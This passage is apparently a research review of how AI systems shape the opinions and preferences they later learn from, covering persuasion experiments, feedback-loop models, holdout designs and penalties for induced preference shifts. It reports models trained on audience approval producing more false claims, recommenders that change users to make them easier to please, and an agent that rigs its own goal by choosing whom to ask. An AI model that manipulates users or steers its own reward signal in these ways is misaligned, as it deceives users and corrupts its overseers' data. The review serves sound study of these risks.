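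The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than its users, both of which would work against lock-in. It omits conversations between users too, which would favor lock-in by giving old evidence more routes back to the system.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumptions. Each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start, and each new belief is an average whose weights add up to one. Certainty can't build up, so there is no threshold like the one above. Everyone always ends up agreeing, and the paper studies how far their shared belief is from the average of all the original evidence.

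In the main case, a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves, so the majority's evidence already counts for too much. An AI system that retrains quickly copies this imbalance and feeds it back. If retraining is slow enough, some ways of weighting the training data improve on having no AI system at every level of segregation and AI use considered, but if it is fast enough, practically none do. For the proof to hold with a majority twice the size of the minority, the range of segregation has to include very divided societies, where people are more than 40 times as likely to form links within their own group as outside it. Still, the result suggests that feedback can distort what people believe even when trust is too low for lock-in.

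Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a language model playing 100 people who consulted an authority that had learned from them. On four political and social topics, opinions that had been spread out ended up bunched near one extreme. But the instructions told each simulated person that the authority had expertise, and forbade answers such as "it's a complex issue". With instructions like these, the agreement and the extremity aren't surprising. (The researchers' test on real chat logs comes later.)

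### Models and tastes that evolve together

In the lock-in model, people learn about something that stays the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, a generative model, which produces text or images, offers users several candidates, and the developer trains the next version on their favourites. Earlier models of this process mostly assumed fixed preferences.

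The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^(τ × score). The score measures how well the candidate's features match the users' current preferences, and τ measures how consistently they pick what they like. With two candidates, this is the same kind of formula as the one for pairwise ratings. Two rules then update the model and the preferences:

new share of an output = (1 − η) × its share in reference data + η × its share among the picks

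new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new model's output

The reference data are real examples that stay the same from round to round. η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks, and β is the speed at which people come to like what they see.

Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers 90% of the time and blunt ones 10%, and its users slightly prefer bluntness, scoring blunt answers 0.52 and flattering ones 0.48. Let τ be 5 and β be 0.1, with no reference data and a very large number of candidates. Each round then multiplies the ratio of flattering to blunt answers by e^(5 × (flattering score − blunt score)). If preferences never changed, the ratio would fall by 18% a round, and blunt answers would be in the majority after 11 rounds.

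When users' preferences can change, nearly all answers end up flattering. After one round, the share of flattering answers has dipped to 88%, but users have seen so many of them that their scores have reversed, to 0.52 for flattering answers and 0.48 for blunt ones. After five rounds, more than 99% of answers are flattering, so users get what they now like, although they preferred blunt ones at the start.

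Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any single output can take over completely if the model and the users both start close enough to it. They call this "winner lock-in". With enough reference data, the system reaches the same long-run outcome from any starting point.

The theorem requires a much larger share of reference data than the flattery example needs. In the example, if the reference data are half flattering and half blunt, picks can make up as much as 28% of the training data and the chatbot still settles at an even split, wherever it starts. If picks make up 50%, the same chatbot ends at 73% flattery, while one that began with mostly blunt answers and users who slightly preferred flattery would end at 27%. When τ is 5, the theorem guarantees a single outcome only if picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. Even if users chose almost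 at random, the guarantee would cover only shares below one sixth. The researchers say that their bounds describe the worst case, and their experiments were stable at 10%.

The main experiments retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on pictures from ten classes. When the simulated users initially wanted only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats came to dominate when the users initially wanted only cats. When 90% of the training data was real images, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

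These experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes. A formula made all the choices, and β was only 0.01, so in 20 rounds preferences could move at most 18% of the way toward what the generator produced. Airplanes came to dominate mainly because the simulated users wanted airplanes from the start, and fixed preferences would have given much the same result. The experiments do support the simpler claim that retraining on people's picks magnifies a preference until little else is left.

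Reference data have a less obvious drawback when the system is learning values. In the single long-run outcome, users' preferences match the model's average output, whatever they wanted at the start. The reference data and their share of the mix determine that output, so whoever chooses them also decides what people will come to like. This assumes that people have no lasting attachment to their original tastes. If they kept some attachment, the outcome would depend partly on those tastes. The reference data must also stay outside the feedback loop between the model and its users, which is easier to ensure with photographs of airplanes than with moral judgements.

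### Influence as a by-product and as a source of reward

A simple test for telling the flattering chatbot from the system that converted Bob is whether the system would still act the same way if it could not change people's minds. If Bob could not be converted, every conspiracy theory would score −100 and the best policy under real-time reward would be to do nothing, so the system shows him conspiracy theories because they change him. In the other models, the AI system would still average its users' estimates if nobody listened to it, and the developer would still retrain on people's picks if their tastes never changed.

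Researchers disagree about whether to use the word "incentive" for both. Tom Everitt and colleagues reserve a related term for cases where the system could do better by controlling the thing in question, which fits Bob's system. Carroll and colleagues also count side effects, if every best policy changes how people develop, because an accidental change can be just as harmful. This seems right for the person affected, but the narrower definition is more useful for predicting what a more capable system would do. A better optimiser of Bob's approval would find quicker ways to convert him, while a chatbot that only imitates people's picks would gain nothing from finding them.

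A developer can turn the second kind of system into the first without noticing. In the flattery example, average approval starts at 0.48 and rises to 1 once the system produces only flattery, because users have come to like what they get. If the developer mixes in enough balanced reference data, approval settles at 0.5. Suppose she tries training with and without this data for a year and keeps the method that users rate more highly. Her choice rewards the method that changed users more, even though neither method itself rewards changing them.

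## Evidence that AI systems change the opinions they could learn

In the flattery example, users came to like what the chatbot produced, and the developer trained the next version on their choices. For this to happen outside a model, four things have to be true:

1. The AI system changes what people think, or at least what they say.
2. The change lasts until someone records it.
3. The changed answers enter training and alter the next model.
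4. The next model influences people in the same direction again.

Experiments with real people provide good evidence for the first and some for the second. Most of the evidence for the third comes from simulated feedback, and nobody has yet demonstrated all four together.

### One conversation and the months after it

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI changes opinions and whether the change lasts. People recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

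The AI systems, which were instructed to persuade people by giving them information, raised agreement by about 14 points more than the non-political chat did. Elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3 points, and ordinary crowd workers raised it by 4.7. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. People could hardly tell the false claims from the true ones. A preference recorded after such a conversation might therefore rest on a false claim, and the rating would look the same as one based on true claims.

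Most of the effect later faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people re-rated their proposals five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers had. When people received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

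The amount of influence in a developer's data therefore depends on when she collects it. A rating given right after one of these conversations would contain about 13 points of influence, while a survey ten months later would contain about 2. Developers often collect ratings right afterwards because the user still has the answer on the screen.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Few people would debate policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

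One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
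|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% range for the change in points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range. This is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain. The hidden arguments had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. On the yes-or-no version of the question, their effect could easily have been zero.

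The hidden arguments had less effect than the open conversation partly because they were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But even people who received a hidden argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

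Time may also have weakened them. The estimated effect was 0.10 among people who had an opening for such an argument in the last day before the final survey, but 0.06 when Velez and colleagues included openings from the whole last week. This is only a hint that the effect fades within days, because what people chose to talk about determined which group they were in.

The effects did not build up either. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend, and people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for hidden arguments were no more persuaded than the rest. However, even this group received fewer than two on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a chatbot that makes the same point every day.

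A side experiment gives better evidence on whether the changes last. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A developer who surveyed users monthly could record a change that lasts this long.

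The comparison group in the main experiment also used an AI chatbot for eight weeks. The 1-point estimate therefore measures the added effect of the secret instructions, since any influence of the chatbot's ordinary answers would have affected everyone equally. Measuring opinions without a chatbot's influence would have required a group that didn't use one.

Users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They did not measurably cut their use during the experiment, but if those who suspected persuasion eventually left, their departure alone could raise the chatbot's average rating.

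### A chatbot that asks questions

An AI system can also influence opinions without arguing for anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

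Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the video groups. The score includes how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments, among other things. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same AI model served as both chatbot and judge, so it may have favoured people who had picked up its way of talking. The researchers did check its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

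Opinions changed earlier with the chatbot, but not more overall. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had changed by an average of 0.73 points since the start in the chatbot groups and 0.79 in the video groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. The direction of change was also similar.

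A survey straight after the chatbot session would thus have found an effect that was gone half an hour later, because the other groups had caught up. Li and colleagues did not contact people again after the session, so the experiment gives no evidence about lasting change. The effect also disappeared for a different reason than the one Hackenburg and colleagues observed, which faded as people drifted back toward their old views.

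More than one in six people in the video group changed their answers after watching something irrelevant. Without this group, the study might have attributed the full 30% rate of change to the chatbot, when the chatbot's own contribution was closer to 13 percentage points.

### Opinions that change without any AI

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this background instability for moral choices. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like age-related benefit, number of dependent children, drinking habits and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

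When the same pair of patients came up again, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so less often when nearly every consideration favoured one patient than when the considerations were balanced.

This alone is not necessarily a problem for a reward model, because the usual formula for pairwise ratings already allows for raters whose values are fixed but whose ratings are inconsistent. This inconsistency makes the scores less precise, which collecting more ratings can fix.

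Real change is harder to deal with, and the data show signs of it. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak. Models trained on one session also tended to get worse over time at predicting the choices of the least stable people. This decline was clear in three of four tests.

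The least stable people were harder to predict to begin with. Models that were each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices, but that model was less accurate for both groups.

Some people relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. A developer should trust their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both. If the experiment had included a chatbot, its influence would have been a third possible explanation. The researchers would have needed a comparison group without the chatbot to isolate that influence, and even then they could have estimated only its average effect, not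 whether it had changed a particular person.

### When AI rewrites what people say

A developer can also record a change of opinion when nobody has changed their mind. Social networks have offered tools that rewrite a user's post, and LinkedIn had one for more than two years. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour).

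When one of Google's models edited posts, it moved them toward the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism, where it moved them the other way. Most other models showed similar patterns. The models can't just have been making each post more forceful, because that would have moved posts on opposite sides in opposite directions. But the classifiers score a text by its resemblance to earlier human posts, so some of the measured changes in opinion may be changes in style.

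If a developer collects the edited posts as examples of what people think, the bias enters her data even if the edits persuaded neither the writers nor their readers. Filtering out machine-written text would help with posts like these, but less with speech. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words typical of language models have become more common in podcasts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. In each round, a person's opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight λ, and the posts she reads. The AI system moves every post part of the way toward an opinion of its own and keeps a share m of the distance between the two. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, then

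long-run shift in average opinion = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

Suppose the average opinion is 50 out of 100, and the AI system moves each post a tenth of the way toward 80. The one-off bias is then 3 points, and m is 0.9. The average opinion eventually shifts by 14.2 points if λ = 0.1, 5.7 points if λ = 0.3, and 1.9 points if λ = 0.6. The product m(1 − λ) is the fraction of each shift that carries over into the next round, like the slope k in repeated polls.

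In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure depends on assumptions about how stubborn people are and how many use the tool. The study measured the bias in the edits but only simulated its effect on people's opinions.

The company running the tool can also create or remove such a bias. The social network X has a feature that uses the chatbot Grok to explain other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half backed the post and 4% opposed it. The difference came mainly from a single instruction to give "truthful and based insights" that challenged mainstream narratives. Without it, neither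 measure of bias was statistically significant.

### From changed answers to a changed model

The next question is whether a shift in people's answers would alter a model trained on those answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same language model on feedback from different simulated audiences, one with 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse. The simulated feedback followed the answers real Democrats and Republicans gave in surveys.

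The researchers then asked both copies 160 questions that were not in their training and that sharply divide the parties. The copies gave different answers to 41%, 21% or 12% of the questions, depending on which of three models they were made from. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. With one model, this difference also appeared on whole subjects that the researchers had left out of training.

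Some of this disagreement could be chance, because training the same model twice rarely gives identical results. When both copies learned from the whole population, they disagreed on 3.8% of questions, compared with 31.9% when they learned from separate audiences. This was a single run with a smaller model, but it suggests that most of the disagreement came from the feedback.

The two audiences were deliberately very different. On a question that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support, the first audience would be 66% in favour and the second 34%. That 32-point gap is far larger than the 1 or 2 points by which hidden arguments shift opinion, or the similar shift that remains months after an open argument. With milder training, the copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. A chatbot that shifted its users' opinions by a point or two would probably change its successor very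 little in one round of training.

Larger differences could arise if people with different politics choose different chatbots. Törnberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers combined this result with their own training results in a simulation, and the models diverged as each attracted and learned from its own audience. This did not require users' opinions to change. Whether it is happening now depends on how much companies train on their own users' feedback and whether they balance it, and the simulation cannot show either.

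### Training for an audience's approval

Developers can also reward a model directly for pleasing an audience. Williams and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tried it with simulated customers, voters and social media users. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or news posts. Another language model, playing 20 different people, picked one from each pair. The researchers then trained the models to write more like the chosen texts and, in a second version, to predict the audience's reasons as well. A separate AI judge looked for falsehoods.

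The table gives the results for the second version. A gain of 5 means the trained model beat the original in 55% of comparisons.

| Task and model | Gain in audience preference (points) | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
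| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although most of the increases were small in absolute terms. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The paper reports relative increases, which look larger. It gives the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% as 188.6%. Its summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from a Llama model, and the disinformation figure came from a Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points.

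El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on a simulated audience had therefore produced pitches that real people also liked better. The check did not cover the other tasks or the Qwen model.

The simulated audience's preferences stayed the same, so these models did not learn to change anyone's values. They gained approval partly by giving the audience false beliefs about what it was judging. This is a simpler problem than converting Bob to conspiracy theories, but it would also corrupt a reward model, because a customer who chooses the silicone case may have chosen it only because they wanted silicone.

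Approval doesn't always favour the more persuasive reply. Velez and colleagues took 437 of their users' opening messages and generated two replies to each, one with the instructions for hidden persuasion and one with those for open persuasion. A publicly available reward model scored the hidden version 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on ordinary ratings might therefore discourage the kind of argument that moves people most in a single conversation more than it discourages a passing remark that they barely notice.

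### Looking for the whole loop in chat logs

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote that no one had yet studied the complete loop, in which AI makes people's work more alike and that work trains the next AI. Qiu and colleagues, who also proved the lock-in theorem, came closest to testing it directly by analyzing real conversations. They used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT on a separate website over one year. They argued that if new versions learn from people influenced by earlier ones, people's messages should become less varied, and this decline in variety should speed up when a new version arrives.

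To measure variety, they extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups nearer the root. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The measure is

diversity = 1 − log(average of N/n) / log N

Here N is the size of the whole tree, and n is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If every pair has only the root in common, N/n is 1 and diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0. If every pair in a tree of a million concepts shares a branch of a thousand, diversity is 0.5.

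The formula gives a lot of weight to repetition. If one pair in 100 is identical and the other 99 share only the root, the average of N/n is about 10,000 and diversity falls to 0.33. A few people who keep returning to one subject could therefore lower the measured diversity a lot. The researchers reduced this risk by removing nearly 98,000 conversations that began with the same text as many others. Most of the removed conversations probably came from automated uses of the site.

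Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. The rise would be hard to explain if learning from users made everyone's concerns more alike. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but doubt that this accounts for such a large difference.

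They then tested whether the trend changed direction or speed when the website switched to a new version. On the main measure, it turned downward at all three switches in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. A downward turn can also be a slower rise, so GPT-3.5 could show both results. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where the change was not significant on four of six measures of diversity and was upward on one of those four.

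Because new versions might also have attracted different users, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages after more or fewer version switches, adjusting for the date, language and other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). Since all six came from the same messages, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

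Even a clear drop would not show that training on users' messages had caused it. A new version can differ from the last in abilities, style and the requests it refuses, and any of these could change what people write. If it handled moral questions more cautiously, people might ask fewer of them, causing the same drop even if the developer had never used anyone's feedback. The conversations also don't show what data each version was trained on. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version learned from recent human data and that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general.

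The variety of concepts people mention also does not measure the variety of their opinions. A thousand people arguing about abortion, half on each side, may all mention the same few concepts. If they start arguing about taxes and religion as well, the diversity of concepts rises, even if they all come to agree about abortion.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and say they "aren't yet certain why" diversity drops after a switch. To find out, someone would have to release two new versions at the same time, identical except that only one had learned from recent users, and randomly choose who gets which. Only a company that trains its own chatbot could do this. (Randomised holdouts, which use the same principle, come next.)

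## Ways to estimate and limit the measurer's influence

Correcting for a measurement's influence may be easier with share prices and elections than when a developer is learning people's values. A company's earnings partly anchor its share price. If index funds push the price far above what the earnings can support, traders can make money by selling, which may be a large part of why the index effect has almost vanished. The anchor is loose because, as Soros argued, a high price can itself raise earnings, but traders can still compare the two. An election has no such anchor, but once the polling stations close, reactions to polls can no longer change the count.

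When a chatbot changes people's values, for example by making a million people fonder of flattery, there may be no profit in reversing the change and no date on which their values become final. Reversing the change might also be wrong. A share price far above what the company's earnings can justify is a mistake, but someone who changes her mind about eating meat after a long talk with a farmer may have learned something.

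### Holding some people back

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group of people who don't get the figure or system that others get. The candidate in the earlier examples has an unpublished level of 55%, and her voters expect her to get 50%. A researcher shows one group a poll that puts her at 40%, another a poll that puts her at 60%, and the holdout no poll.

| Group | Average support |
|---|---|
| Holdout | 55.00 |
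| Saw 40% | 53.65 |
| Saw 60% | 56.35 |

The two polls were 20 points apart and the groups that saw them differed by 2.7 points, so the response slope is 2.7/20, or 0.135. The average among the holdout group, who saw no poll, is the level without publication, which cannot be calculated from the two exposed groups alone.

A researcher who knows the slope can also work backwards from a figure that everyone has seen:

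unpublished level = support − k × (published figure − prior belief)

Suppose people expected a poll to show 50% support, it shows 60%, and support is then 56.35%. With the American slope of 0.135, support without publication would have been 56.35 − 0.135 × 10, or 55%. The slope's 95% range was 0.06 to 0.21, so the estimate could range from 54.25% to 55.75%. This method is less reliable than a holdout because it requires knowing what people expected beforehand and assumes that publication has no effect apart from the figure.

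A chatbot developer could do something similar by varying how often the assistant praises users' work, say in 20% of replies for one group and 40% for another. Later she would ask both groups to rate the same set of blunt and flattering answers. If people rated only their own assistant's answers, she could not tell whether the ratings differed because the users had changed or because the answers were different.

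### How many people it takes

Suppose the researcher wants to detect that 2.7-point difference, and answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 32.5. (That is slightly more than if people were spread evenly from 0 to 100.) She uses a 5% significance test, so she counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. She also wants 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect a true effect of this size. For that, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in all. The number of people in each group is then

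n = 2 × 2.8² × 32.5² / 2.7² ≈ 2,270

With groups this large, the standard error of the difference is about 0.96 points, and 2.7 points is 2.8 times that. The required group size grows with the square of the precision, so detecting small effects requires large groups.

| Shift to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 8.1 points | 250 |
| 2.7 points | 2,270 |
| 1.9 points | 4,590 |
| 1 point | 16,600 |

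The 8.1 points are the effect of seeing 80% instead of 20% in the American experiment, and the 1.9 points are what remained of AI persuasion after several months. Using more extreme figures reduces the number of people needed, as long as participants still believe the figures. Asking everyone the same question beforehand also reduces it. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the number needed by 64%, to about 820 per group for a 2.7-point shift.

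A company with millions of users can easily find 2,270 people, but keeping them away from chatbots for a year is harder. If a third of the holdout group starts using a rival product with the same effect, the expected difference shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.8, and the experiment needs about 5,100 people per group. The company also has to withhold something useful from people who might want it.

### When the holdout hears about it anyway

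These calculations assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's answers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that without this assumption, the effect of changing a system for one user may not extend to changing it for everyone. The assumption is reasonable for clicks on search results over a short period, because people rarely see what others click, but much less reasonable for opinions, which people discuss.

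Suppose average agreement with some view would be 50 if chatbots didn't exist. A chatbot raises it to 53 among its users, who talk to friends in the holdout and raise their agreement to 51. The estimated effect is then 2 points instead of 3, and the estimated unpublished level is 51 instead of 50. The more users talk to people in the holdout, the smaller the chatbot's influence appears. If the whole population used the chatbot, users might also reinforce one another's views, and an experiment on scattered individuals wouldn't measure that effect.

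One solution is to randomise whole towns or schools, so that most of the people someone talks to are in the same group as she is. But people in the same town tend to give similar answers, so each additional person provides less information. With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same town, each group needs roughly twice as many people, or 4,500 across 90 towns. People can also still talk to friends elsewhere.

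The problem is worse when no unexposed population is left. A holdout that begins today will consist largely of people who have already used chatbots or read text written with their help. Taking the chatbot away from them measures the effect of stopping, and someone who has come to expect praise may go on expecting it. People who have never used a chatbot are a poor substitute, because they probably differ in age, work and interests. The developer can still estimate a slope between two versions, but she can no longer observe the unpublished level.

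Researchers who can't randomise can sometimes use near-ties, as economists did at the boundary between the two Russell indices. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on such an estimate from search advertising. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, 21% more than the second slot's usual rate. Near-ties can show how much a ranking affects choices close to a cutoff, but chatbots have few such cutoffs.

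### Publishing later, asking earlier

Delayed publication and bans on early exit polls are meant to keep a figure from influencing people before they have answered. The French overseas voting reform is the best evidence that this timing matters, but the Belgian and Swiss exit polls showed that a ban doesn't stop news from crossing the border. Under a ban on campaign polls, a voter trying to judge whether a small party will reach 5% would also lack the recent poll she needs, while parties and wealthy traders could still pay for private ones. A fabricated poll would be harder to refute if honest pollsters had to stay silent.

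A delay works less well when there is no closing date. A developer could collect all her ratings before releasing a new version, which would protect the ratings from that version's influence but not from that of earlier versions.

An easier method is to ask people privately before showing them anyone else's answer. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) used such interviews to reduce groupthink and to keep people from anchoring on the first view they heard. It did not test the interviews separately, but the Music Lab visitors who saw no download counts show that independent answers can be a useful baseline. However, first answers may be poorly informed, and people may defend an answer simply because they have given it. Asking privately also excludes only other participants' influence, not a chatbot's.

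A *dated baseline* is a set of answers that a developer collected at a known time, ideally before the system was in wide use, and left unchanged. Rodemann and colleagues' result about keeping the first model supports this approach. However, people's needs change for reasons unrelated to the system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a novice who becomes an expert and no longer wants every term explained. A chatbot that kept following her first answers would annoy her. It is therefore safer to compare later answers with the baseline than to train on it, but even the comparison can't show how much of the change the chatbot caused.

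### Penalties for changing people's preferences

Before working on the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed making such changes costly. Their method has three steps:

1. From records of what users saw and chose, train a model that predicts how their preferences will develop.
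2. Use it to simulate how a new recommender would change those preferences before releasing it.
3. Train the recommender to please users as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become if the items had been chosen at random.

Carroll and colleagues call the preferences that develop under random recommendations "natural". Suppose a recommender adds up the scores a video would get under a user's present, initial and natural preferences. A sensational video that scores 10, −5 and −4 totals 1, while a cooking video that scores 6, 5 and 4 totals 15, so the recommender shows her the cooking video.

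They tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The table shows each recommender's total score over ten rounds. The short-sighted versions considered only the next choice, and the long-term versions considered all ten.

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
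| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pleased its users most, but largely by moving them to preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalty prevented most of this. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive than it looks because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The score on present preferences, which stands for engagement, fell by 30%. The paper calls this slight, but the drop would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

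These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned model of the users instead, the penalised recommender still did better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model had estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. Optimising against a model of people tends to exploit the model's errors, and real people would be harder to model than these simulated ones. The simulation also doesn't show how often recommenders benefit from changing users in practice, because the researchers designed it so that they would.

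Random recommendations are also an odd definition of natural development, since someone who watches random videos is still influenced by whatever the catalogue contains most of. The penalty also applies to good changes, so it would discourage getting Diana off the couch as well as converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will wrongly penalise some harmless recommenders.

### Goals that a system cannot choose for itself

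In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) set a stricter standard, which is that the learning process must not let a system's actions affect what its goal turns out to be. In their example, an AI agent must become either a banker or a doctor, and it learns which goal is correct by asking a parent. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points if that is the correct goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 point if that is the correct goal.

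If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is *uninfluenceable*. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *riggable*. The agent would ask the mother even if it lost a point by doing so, because it would end up with 9 points instead of 1.

Ruling out this kind of steering isn't always enough. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can change its goal to losing. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it must help win, so the process is *unriggable* by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, but the change gives the agent a much easier task.

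Researchers trained agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money above and a stethoscope below. When the agent could predict that its mother would say "banker", it still asked her before taking the money, because its goal was not set until it heard her answer. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, which scored 4.9 points by the agent's own measure but −0.1 by the correct goal. A chatbot that influenced its own training data might similarly avoid questions whose answers would make its job harder.

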